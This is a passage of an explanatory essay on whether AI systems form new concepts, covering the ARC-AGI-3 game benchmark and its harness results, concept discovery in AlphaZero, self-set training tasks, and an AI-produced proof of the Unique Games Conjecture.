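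The history supports the claim that general relativity took more than generalising from data, but it does not show that language models can only generalise from data. In May 2026, an AI system refuted an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked on the orbit study with Vafa, sees a real conceptual advance in the refutation. According to Zhang Jiaxin, Mullainathan's reason is that the system introduced small new abstractions, although it also combined ideas already in the mathematical literature.

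## ARC-AGI-3: games whose rules the player must work out

A model that has read modern physics cannot show that it would have thought of relativity by itself, so Hla and others turned to old books. Another solution is to invent rules that no book contains. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) does this with 135 small computer games designed by the foundation's own studio. Nobody tells the player how a game works or what counts as winning, so the player must find out by trying things.

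The games are the third in a series of tests that began with a 2019 paper by François Chollet, who later co-founded the foundation. The first two, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, consist of puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle has a few pairs of grids, before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. No two puzzles have the same rule, and those in ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, usually combine two or more rules. People take about five minutes on average to solve one. The solver gets all the evidence at once in these puzzles, whereas an ARC-AGI-3 player has to gather it by acting in the game.

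### Inside a game

At each turn, the player receives a grid of 64 × 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours, and a list of legal actions. Depending on the game, these include up to five keys, an undo and a click on any cell. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help. The prompt that the foundation gave language models at launch began "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and the rest covered only how to submit a move.

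In the game cd82, for example, one key rotates a container and another pours paint. The player has to discover that the container must face the right way before it is dipped, and that the aim is to reproduce a small picture in the top left corner.

The games rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge: objects persist and collide, shapes have symmetries and insides, things fall and bounce, and some things pursue goals. They leave out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". Each game has several levels, starting with an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far.

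The games also had to differ from each other. The foundation tests this by comparing program lengths, a measure similar to the description length that DreamCoder minimises. Two games are probably too similar if one program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If each separate solution takes 100 lines, a joint program of 100 lines would mean the games are probably too similar. A library of program parts from one game should therefore save only limited work on the next.

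The foundation published 25 of the games as a demonstration. It keeps 55 "semi-private" ones for testing commercial models and another 55 for its competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanics.

### How the scoring works

The score depends on how many actions a system takes compared with people. If *h* is the human figure for level *l* and *a* is the system's, the score for that level is

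$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2$$

A system that needs 20 actions where people need 10 gets (10/20)² = 25%, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. The limit of 1.15 prevents a lucky shortcut on one level from inflating the total.

Later levels count for more, partly because a player can win some early ones by luck. Random play wins the first level of one public game, ls20, about once in 355 attempts. If a system completes *k* of a game's *n* levels, its score for the game is

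$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

where *S* is zero for unfinished levels. In a five-level game, a system that plays as efficiently as people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15 = 40%. If it takes twice as many actions on those levels, it scores 10%. The final result is the average over all games. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a system can reason for as long as it likes between them.

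The foundation got its human figures by paying 486 members of the public to try 414 candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game without having seen it before, and a game could enter the benchmark only if at least two of them finished it. The human figure for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, or the higher of the two middle numbers if an even number of people did.

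The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that some people solved each game, not that a typical person would solve them all. The forum user momom2 objects that the foundation sets the human score at 100% without analysing how many people succeed, and that the limit of 1.15 hides performance far above the human level. Both criticisms are fair, so "human level" only loosely describes a score of 100%. They matter less to the question of whether a system can work out hidden rules.

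### From 0.5% to 100%

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Completing only the first level of a five-level game at human speed earns 6.7% on that game, so models seldom managed even that. Karten reports in *Continual Harness* that the best verified score was still only 1.5% on 30 June. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, which Zeng, Wang and colleagues cite as background to their own system in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*.

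GPT-6 Astra then scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September, describes the two setups. In the standard harness, used for every company's models, a model carries only the notes it chooses to keep into later turns. The "provider adapter" uses the memory features that the model's maker built. For Astra, these preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compact long conversations so that it can continue. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the results that the foundation released on 4 December.

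| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

Entrants in the foundation's public competition must use open-source systems that run offline. The company Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25%, compared with 24% for the previous year's winner.

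A modest score doesn't require a model of the rules. The winner of a 2025 preview contest with three hidden games was a neural network that predicted which actions would change the picture. It tried as many of those actions as it could to find a winning combination, and scored 12.58%. A score near 100% would be hard to reach this way because every wasted action lowers the score.

### Astra's shorthand

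ARC Prize looked through records of Astra's games to see how it kept track of what it had learned. Astra's notes listed objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans, partly in a compact notation that it made up as it played. The first two examples below come from the game s5i5, in which the player clicks controls to change the lengths of coloured mechanisms. The third comes from another game, wa30.

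| Astra's note | What it records |
|---|---|
| `9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)` | Where to click for each operation |
| `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1` | A plan: changes to mechanisms 8 and 10, in order |
| `Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west` | The player's position, what it is carrying and its direction at turn 5 |

The numbers 8, 9, 10 and 14 are colour codes from the grid. Astra turned them into names for things that have a length, and combined them with operations that change it. In "extend8 to3", both the mechanism and the target length could be replaced, so the expression has places for two variables. Together with the list of controls, such notes form a small symbolic model, since they imply what the grid should look like after each click.

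The notation is built from equals signs, coordinates and words such as "rotate", which all come from human mathematics, code and English. Astra chose what to name and supplied the rules that connect the names. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, but found Astra's more precise and dense. In 2021, Santoro and colleagues had found little sign that language models would form new concepts in pursuit of a goal. Astra formed new concepts to win a game, and the launch prompt contained no request for a notation.

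In the standard harness, Astra has to rely on its notes for anything the current grid doesn't show. The notes therefore almost certainly affect how it plays, although ARC Prize reports no experiment that altered a note to see whether the next moves changed. The notes seem to have left out things Astra needed. At maximum reasoning effort, it scored 62.7% with notes and 98.6% with the provider adapter, which also preserves its reasoning. Outsiders cannot read that reasoning, so it is unknown how much Astra relied on anything like this shorthand in its near-perfect runs.

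ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness in which it could write and run code. In tu93, a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find its way through the maze. It then added programs to handle combat, model the guards' patrols, and compare its predictions with what happened on the grid. This is closer to how a scientist tests a theory, and anyone can read the resulting programs. But the people who set the human baseline had neither code nor a notepad, so ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of Astra and its tools.

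With the provider adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. The foundation now reports that leading models usually play about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works, although it had expected AI systems to need more exploration than people even in games they eventually solved. Because Astra took few actions, it had limited experience with each game, but it used a lot of computing. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while the foundation paid people roughly $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses.

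### How earlier models went wrong

A few months earlier, the foundation had studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the study found both models often noticed what a single action did but could not combine such observations. In the game cd82, Opus knew by its fourth step that one key rotated the container and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never worked out that it had to align the container before dipping it.

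The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 treated ls20 as possibly similar to the arcade game Breakout, which has bricks and a paddle, although ls20 is about matching key combinations. In other cases the models misidentified games as Tetris, Frogger or Pong. The knowledge people had supplied through training misled the models, because a loose visual resemblance led them to apply a whole set of wrong rules.

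Winning a level could reinforce a wrong theory of the game. In ka59, the player has to push objects and match shapes. Opus finished the first level in 37 actions on the theory that a click teleports the character, because the level was simple enough to win that way. It treated the win as confirmation, carried the theory into the second level and never recovered.

Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, attributed the difference between the two models to compression. Opus compressed its observations into "a confident but wrong theory", while GPT-5.5 struggled to compress them at all and went from one possibility to the next. Astra seems to have avoided both problems, since its notes kept a few rules and left out most of what was on the grid. But ARC Prize did not repeat the error analysis on Astra, so the comparison relies on selected examples.

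Memory limits may partly explain some of the earlier failures. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored about three times as high when it could keep its reasoning between moves and compact long conversations. With both settings on, it completed all six levels of cd82, where no leading model had got past the first level under the official setup. A model that loses its reasoning between moves might well fail to connect the rotating container with the paint.

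### What a change of harness can show

The provider adapter doesn't change Astra's weights, so the gap between 62.7% and 99.9% cannot come from a difference in training. A score in one harness can therefore greatly understate what a model can work out. This makes the sub-1% scores from March weaker evidence of inability than they seemed at the time, but finding out how much weaker would require rerunning those models with better memory.

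The gap also depended on how much Astra reasoned before each move. Its standard scores ranged from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, including one labelled "none". That setting should leave little hidden reasoning to preserve, so much of the benefit probably came from a better record of the game so far.

The contents of a harness matter more to the question of human input than the size of the gap. Astra's adapter contains no information about the games. It restores the memory of earlier thoughts that human players keep between moves. Chollet drew a similar line in July, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He accepts general settings that any customer can use, but rules out harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. The foundation still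 thinks a truly general system should be able to manage with visible notes alone, but it now reports both scores.

Other harnesses contain more human help. The foundation had researchers develop harnesses on three public games, then tried them on the rest of the public set. In a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% on its own and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University. In another game, it scored 0% with and without the harness. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper takes this as evidence that the harness supplied a strategy that happened to suit the first game. However, the Duke harness mainly let the model write code to search its own history. Given the results with the provider adapter, better memory may explain much of the 97.1% as well.

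High scores on the public games are especially hard to interpret. To show this, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on all of them by replaying human moves. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score on the public set from 30% to 100% with AVO, an agent system it first developed to speed up software on graphics chips. NVIDIA did not design AVO for these games, which counts in its favour. But in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, Rodionov (2026) notes about a similar result that a model released after the games may have been trained on them, and that only hidden games can settle whether the ability generalises.

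### Telling a model to write down the rules

Astra made up its notation without being told to. Zeng and colleagues designed Schema, a harness that requires a model to write a description of the game. The model decides which objects and properties on the grid matter, then writes a program that predicts how each action changes them. Schema tests the program against everything that has happened in the game so far. The model revises the program if a prediction is wrong, and uses it to plan moves once the predictions hold.

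Schema scored about 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95% with GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 13% on the same games without Schema. Part of the gain comes from second attempts, because Zeng and colleagues reran every game that scored below 80 with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result. Even so, the method directly addresses the errors described in the foundation's analysis. The teleportation theory in ka59, for example, would have failed as soon as the program predicted a teleport and the character did not move that way.

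The model works out the rules of each game, but people decided that a game should be described by objects, properties and transitions. The planning robots had the same division, since their designers decided that a model of the world should consist of predicates and operators. Schema lets the model choose its own vocabulary but prescribes the method it follows.

It is doubtful that models still need this much instruction. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, used a simpler approach based on the PRO-LONG research, in which the model can search a complete log of the game. The company says PRO-LONG scored about as well as Schema while using 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens than Schema and another specialised harness. An agent by Tufa Labs led the competition in June with a small open model, according to ARC Prize. The agent played by writing Python, and the team found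 that it scored lower with their handmade tools than when it could improvise.

Instructions still play a part in systems that use smaller models. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that test guesses about a game in short bursts of actions and keep files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. The system scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. It did not train on the test games, so it could store what it learned about them only in those files or the model's current context. Frieder credits the result to many design and training choices rather than to any single one.

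### Search without a neural network

All of these systems start from a language model, and it is difficult to list everything that a language model has absorbed from people. Case and Danger built AlexNot, a system for the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that contains no neural network (*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*). It looks for a short program that turns each "before" grid into its "after" grid, and penalises both errors and complexity, much as DreamCoder does. Its search, modelled on evolution, varies the most promising programs and keeps the better ones. Hand-written code guides the search by detecting core-knowledge patterns in the grids.

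AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle at a cost of well under a hundredth of a cent. It formed the rule for each of those puzzles from a handful of examples, with no text to copy the rule from. But people supplied the concepts through the detectors, and AlexNot cannot solve a puzzle whose rule it cannot express. The winner of the first ARC competition, in 2020, was similar. It searched through combinations of hand-made operations and solved about 20% of the easier ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

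Case and Danger combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that had won in 2025 with 24%, and the combination scored 31.53%. The two scores come from different sets of puzzles, so the exact gain is uncertain. AlexNot is now far behind the 2026 winner's 91.25%, and its makers present it as a proof of concept, not as a rival to neural networks. But it shows that a program can infer some hidden rules using a small, readable set of human concepts. A network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. So about a third of these puzzles can be solved without a large language model, though that network presumably learned from many other puzzles of the same type.

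### What people put into the games

Astra received no examples of how to play the hidden games, no list of objects and no guidance during play. Unlike TheoryCoder-2 and the other game-playing agent that invented predicates, it had to work out which coloured cells formed an object. This partly answers Chalmers, French and Hofstadter, who complained that AI programs start from descriptions that people have already divided into parts. The answer is only partial because the games' designers kept the pictures simple so that the difficulty would lie in the reasoning.

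Training supplied much more. A model that has read about mazes, levers and patrols can guess that a game might contain them, even if it has never seen that game. It may also know the style of the test. When the foundation checked Gemini 3 on ARC-AGI-2, the model's reasoning called 3 green and 6 magenta. Those are the benchmark's correct colour codes, but they were not in the prompt, so the model must have learned them from ARC data. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper suggests that some models did well on the older puzzles after training on huge numbers of similar ones, and that AI reasoning depends on how much a model knows about a field. By September, the public ARC-AGI-3 games had been available for more than five months. The hidden games are deliberately different, but a developer could still have trained a model on many other games of the same kind.

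People also shaped the answers. Designers built each hidden rule from concepts that nearly everyone has and that English has words for. Ten testers then tried each game, and the foundation rejected any that fewer than two of them could finish. The rules never change at random, and every level has a definite end. A machine that looks for simple rules about objects is therefore already looking for the right kind of rule. A physicist studying a new phenomenon, by contrast, cannot assume that the right concept already exists or that someone has checked that the problem has a solution.

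Astra can thus form a symbolic model of an unfamiliar system from its own experiments, provided that familiar concepts are enough to describe the system. The games cannot test whether Astra could form a concept that its training lacked, because the designers excluded any game that would need one. ARC Prize acknowledged in September that the games, unlike the real world, have closed-ended rules and goals.

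This limit explains the direction of the next benchmark, ARC-AGI-4, which the foundation plans to launch in early 2027. According to Faisal, it will target what the organisers call the "invention gap" with tasks that require a new idea and not just the application of known ones. The organisers say the AI systems of 2026 can work exhaustively through open problems, including famous ones in mathematics, once someone has stated them formally. ARC-AGI-4 will be harder to score than ARC-AGI-3. The game determines whether a player has won in ARC-AGI-3, but judging an invention requires some way to decide whether an idea is new and useful. Lenat made that decision himself when he sorted AM's concepts into winners and losers.

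## AlphaZero: chess concepts learned without human games

The models that played ARC-AGI-3 had to work out the rules of each game, but they had already learned from a vast amount of human text. By contrast, Google DeepMind gave its game-playing program AlphaZero the rules of chess and the goal of winning, but no human games to learn from. AlphaZero learned the rest, including its chess concepts, by playing against itself until it was stronger than any human.

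AlphaZero has two parts. A neural network estimates which moves in a position are promising and who is likely to win. A search procedure uses these estimates to explore lines of play many moves deep. Training then adjusts the network so that its estimates come closer to what the search found and to how the game ended. As the network improves, the search improves too, which gives the network better results to learn from.

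Since the rules already gave AlphaZero a symbolic model of the game, what it had to form was ways of judging positions.

### Familiar concepts

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for human chess concepts, such as king safety and material advantage, in AlphaZero's network. They fitted linear probes to the network's internal states using about 100,000 human games, according to The Decoder. They used these games to study AlphaZero, not to train it. Many human concepts had a close counterpart in the trained network, although none were there before training. AlphaZero learned the values of the pieces first, then a great deal of basic opening knowledge in a short period of training.

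This is good evidence that a machine can arrive at human concepts without human examples. Presumably, noticing an exposed king helps any player win. But as with the networks trained on orbits, researchers can find only the concepts they think to probe for. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts with up to 85% accuracy, but in the deeper layers accuracy fell to between 50% and 65%. If the deeper layers use other concepts, probing for human ones won't reveal them.

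### Finding a concept without a name

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero for concepts that people lack. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge and represent it as a direction *v* in the network's internal states. In one of the layers they used, a state *z* consists of 16,384 numbers. The direction gives each number a weight, and the weighted sum *v* · *z* measures how strongly the concept is present in that state.

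To find a direction without knowing what it means, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with one it rejected. If a concept motivated the choice, it should be more strongly present along the preferred line. With *z*⁺ for the states in the preferred line and *z*⁻ for those in the rejected one, they looked for

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every move } t$$

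The method minimises the total size of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero, so the concept depends on few numbers. In practice the preferred line has to score strictly higher, because otherwise the minimum would be to set every weight to zero. The method reverses the inequality for a plan that prevents something, such as the loss of a piece.

Suppose each state has only three numbers, and the states after the first move are (2, 5, 1) in the preferred line and (2, 3, 4) in the rejected one. The direction (0, 1, 0) fits because 5 is more than 3, and (0, 0, −1) fits because −1 is more than −4. If the states after the next move are (1, 4, 3) and (1, 2, 1), only the first direction still fits. Each comparison rules out more candidates, so Schut and colleagues also used lines that branch off later from the preferred one.

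They took positions from AlphaZero's games and kept only the positions where two versions of the program, rated 75 points apart, chose different moves. With that gap, the stronger version should score about 61% against the weaker one. The different choices probably reflect something AlphaZero learned late in training.

### Two filters

The search for directions produces many that are useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice.

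The first filter was whether another network could learn the concept. For each direction, they collected "prototypes", positions in which the preferred line scores higher than a rejected one along that direction. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained it to imitate the final version on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. Students trained on prototypes learned faster than those trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

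The comparison with random positions matters because a direction that merely tracked who is winning would satisfy the inequality almost everywhere. Its prototypes would differ little from random positions, so training on them should help no more. However, training on prototypes also helped more than training on random positions when the test positions were random, so some of the benefit may come from prototypes being instructive positions in general, whatever concept they share.

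The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran positions from AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the network and extracted the main directions along which each set varied. They kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games always reconstructed it better than the same number of directions from grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

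A concept that passes the filter fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, but it may still appear in them. The filter also measures what people have played, as AlphaZero's network represents it, and a grandmaster may understand ideas that are rarely played.

### Teaching four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the remaining concepts. Each player received a different set of three or four concepts. The test had three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each. In the first phase, the players proposed a move for each position. In the second, they saw the same positions with AlphaZero's preferred lines. In the third, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

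| Grandmaster | Before instruction | After instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first put it on g5, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, so White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. Without that weakness, the same sacrifice would lose. In another puzzle for this concept, a quiet queen move prepared a pawn sacrifice on the side of the board where White's own king stood. The grandmaster who studied the concept called one of its ideas useful but "not natural", and solved none of four puzzles before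 studying it and two of four afterward.

### Did they learn the concepts?

All four players improved, but that would happen by chance one time in 16 if each were equally likely to get better or worse. The players improved on eight concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. A split at least as uneven as eight to two would happen by chance about 11% of the time.

Schut and colleagues call the result statistically significant, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept and a standard error of 0.12. The average matches the table, which shows a total gain of 11 puzzles over 13 concepts, but the standard error looks too small. With eight gains, three ties and two losses adding up to 11 puzzles, it must be at least 0.3, whatever the size of each gain. The average would still be more than two standard errors above zero, so some improvement is likely, but the evidence is much weaker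 than it would be if the published standard error were correct.

The study's design is a greater source of doubt than its arithmetic. The grandmasters had no comparison group, whereas the student networks were compared with networks trained on random positions. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a player might simply have learned to expect strange, quiet moves, which would raise the score on any puzzle where AlphaZero's move is the right answer. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think it less likely with players of this class, who routinely look for hidden ideas. A second group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions would have tested it. Puzzle difficulty is another problem. The researchers divided the puzzles between the phases at random, but with four per concept, a few easy ones can decide the outcome.

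The study shows that world champions can get better at predicting AlphaZero's moves after brief instruction, but it gives only weak support to the claim that they acquired the particular concepts in AlphaZero's network. Schut and colleagues present it as a proof of concept and ask for a larger trial.

### A direction is not yet a symbol

AlphaZero's directions are abstractions in a fairly clear sense. Each one corresponds to something that different positions share, and a student network that learns from positions chosen using that direction does better on positions it has not seen.

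It is more doubtful that these concepts are symbols, because a symbol has to combine with others by rules. Schut and colleagues graphed how one new concept relates to known ones, such as the amount of space a player controls. But the graph records which concepts tend to occur together or follow one another. It doesn't show that AlphaZero combines two concepts to make a third.

The causal evidence is also incomplete. Researchers could change a language model's answer by swapping its role variables, but a direction that satisfies the inequality above is only known to correlate with the search's preferences. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), the preprint of the grandmaster study, includes an experiment that amplified concepts inside the network, but only concepts that people had labelled. AlphaZero might still choose the same moves if the directions for the new concepts were removed.

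People also did most of the work of turning these features into something others could discuss. The researchers defined a concept as a direction with few non-zero weights, chose which layers to search, set the two filters and wrote the verbal descriptions. They admit that it is "not immediately clear" what the two puzzles above have in common. The grandmasters received only examples, without a name, a definition or a direction. If they formed a concept, they formed it themselves from four positions and AlphaZero's lines, and nobody can yet check whether it matches AlphaZero's.

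Lenat had to tell AM what was interesting, but AlphaZero learned which features of a position mattered just by training to win games. People studied it afterwards to find out what it had learned.

### Problems that a machine sets itself

Self-play gives AlphaZero an opponent of its own strength at every stage, and the rules decide who has won. Most subjects have no matched opponent and no rules that decide the result. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to provide both for reasoning about computer programs. (A different Zhao and colleagues studied human puzzle solvers.) A single language model invents tasks and solves them, and a Python interpreter checks the answers.

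A task has three parts: a program, an input and an output. For a program that doubles numbers, the model might have to predict that 3 gives 6, find an input that gives 6, or write the program after seeing that 3 gives 6 and 5 gives 10. When the model invents a task, its reward depends on *p*, the share of its own attempts that succeed:

$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } p = 0 \text{ or } p = 1 \\ 1 - p & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

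A task scores 0.875 if the system solves it in one of eight attempts, 0.125 if it succeeds in seven, and 0 if it succeeds in all or none. The highest-scoring tasks are therefore those the system can solve, but only rarely.

The researchers gave the model one example, a program that returns its input unchanged, but note that the model could have started without it. A 7-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen2.5, already specialised in code, improved its average score from 23.9 to 39.1 on mathematics tests and from 56.6 to 61.6 on coding tests. Its overall average was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model, which had trained on human-made problems.

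The "zero" in the name refers only to this last stage of training. Qwen2.5 had already learned from large amounts of human text and code, and the gains depended on that start. They grew from 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters to 13.2 with 14 billion, while Llama-3.1 with 8 billion gained only 3.2. Self-set practice apparently helped the models make better use of concepts they had largely learned from human data. *Learning What to Practice* describes two later systems that reintroduce human material. SPICE draws its questions from documents, and R-Few uses labelled examples.

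### Starting from random numbers

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) starts with two small, randomly initialized networks instead of a pretrained model. The generator writes short programs, and the learner predicts the sequences of numbers they print. The generator gets the most reward for sequences that would push the learner further in the direction it has recently been improving. Random noise is hard to predict but gets little reward, because it has no pattern to learn.

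Within 512 rounds, the generator had written programs that print quadratic sequences, cubic sequences and the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. (All the arithmetic wraps around at 256.) Generating programs at random in the same language would have taken more than 53,000 rounds on average to produce any of these. Among 164 million random programs, Cowsik and colleagues found only sequences that rise by a fixed step.

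The debate about AM lacked that comparison. The researchers had added ten ready-made instructions to a language that had only eight, but the random programs had the same instructions, so the notation alone does not explain the results. These programs are also explicit symbolic models, unlike AlphaZero's directions.

The learner acquired abilities that no one had given it examples of. When shown sums, it began to get the lower half of the binary digits right after about four examples and the upper half after about eight, without any change to its weights. It could also reverse strings and look up paired items almost perfectly. A learner trained on random programs showed little of this.

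Some human input remained. People designed the programming language and chose the reward after trying several. They also used samples of web text and DNA to pick the training settings, but never to train the networks. It was also people who recognised the Fibonacci sequence among the programs. No experiment has yet removed such programs to test whether the learner performs worse without them.

The networks had fewer than 25 million parameters. Unlike DreamCoder, the generator could not add instructions to its own language. Cowsik and colleagues suggest that larger systems may need a language in which reusable abstractions develop along with the generator.

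## New ideas in mathematics and AI research

A complex number is a pair of ordinary numbers with a special rule for multiplying pairs, so anyone who knows arithmetic already knows its parts. Mathematicians still count complex numbers as an invention because they could use them to solve equations they couldn't solve before. Nearly every mathematical object is a combination of older ones. When judging whether an AI system has invented something, it is therefore more useful to ask whether the combination was new to specialists and solves problems their existing tools could not than to ask whether its parts were new.

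AM's concept of number does not count as a new idea, because people already had it. AlphaZero's new chess concepts are hard to judge because nobody can define them. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems settled several famous open problems in mathematics, and specialists could compare what the systems wrote with everything the specialists had tried.

### A new code for the Unique Games Conjecture

The computer scientist Subhash Khot posed the Unique Games Conjecture in 2002. It concerns puzzles in which every point of a network gets one of *k* colours, and every link has a rule that matches each colour at one end with exactly one colour at the other. For example, a puzzle might have three points, A, B and C, and three colours numbered 0, 1 and 2, where 2 + 1 counts as 0. If the rules are B = A + 1, C = B + 1 and A = C + 1, all three can hold, because setting A to 0 makes B 1 and C 2, and the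 last rule then gives A = 0 again. If the last rule were A = C instead, at most two of the rules could hold at once.

When some colouring satisfies every rule, a program can find it easily. It picks a colour for one point and follows the rules to all the others, and if it meets a contradiction, it tries the next colour. This method fails once even a few rules have to be broken, because the program can't tell which ones. According to the conjecture, no other method will work well either. For any small ε, there is a number of colours for which it is NP-hard to tell apart two kinds of puzzle:

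- those in which some colouring satisfies at least 1 − ε of the rules
- those in which every colouring satisfies at most ε of them

An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. With ε = 0.01, the program only has to distinguish puzzles that are 99% solvable from those that are at most 1% solvable. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) explains that the problem stays hard even if a poor approximation is acceptable.

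On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a proof by an internal model. Such proofs usually turn a problem already known to be hard into a puzzle. To do this, they must write each colour as a long string of bits that a test can check by reading only a few of them. The best-known way is the *long code*. For *k* colours, it has one entry for every string *x* of *k* bits, and colour *i*'s entry for *x* is the *i*th bit of *x*. With two colours, the possible strings are 00, 01, 10 and 11, so colour 1 becomes 0011 and colour 2 becomes 0101. With 20 colours, the code has more than a million entries.

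A noise test then picks a random string *x*, flips each bit with probability, say, 1%, and compares the table's entries for the old and new strings. A codeword depends on a single bit of *x*, so the two entries agree 99% of the time. A table filled in by majority vote, with a 1 wherever most of the bits in *x* are 1, encodes no particular colour, and for large *k* its entries agree only about 94% of the time. Proofs use gaps like this one between codewords and other tables.

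Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years, began reading OpenAI's manuscript the evening it came out. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published her messages in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). She reports that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". The code is built recursively and is neither the long code nor the more compact "short code". She still thinks there may be a proof using the half-space code, which she considers more natural.

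These were one reader's first impressions, but someone who has spent years with the existing codes is well placed to recognise an unfamiliar one. Codes, noise tests and recursion were all in the literature, so the new code belongs to a familiar family. But pairs and multiplication were also known before complex numbers, and two decades of work with the known codes had not produced a proof.

Dor Minzer of MIT and two doctoral students took the same kind of step on a related problem. They had proved a weaker variant of the conjecture, in which four colours at one end of a link can match the same colour at the other. Their proof used a new error-correcting code of their own, according to *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu. When they heard rumours about OpenAI's proof, they rushed out a 95-page preprint. There is little reason to credit Minzer's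 team with an invention but not the model.

The model still depended on people for the problem, which Khot had stated exactly, and for the literature on codes. Because OpenAI also released a version of the proof for the proof checker Lean, people only need to confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture, which is far less work than reading the proof. Formal checking matters for a release this large. Huxiu counts 722 manuscripts and reports that OpenAI withdrew three the next day and patched 14 because of sign errors. According to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide on the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's website, OpenAI warned that some results without a formal version "could have issues".

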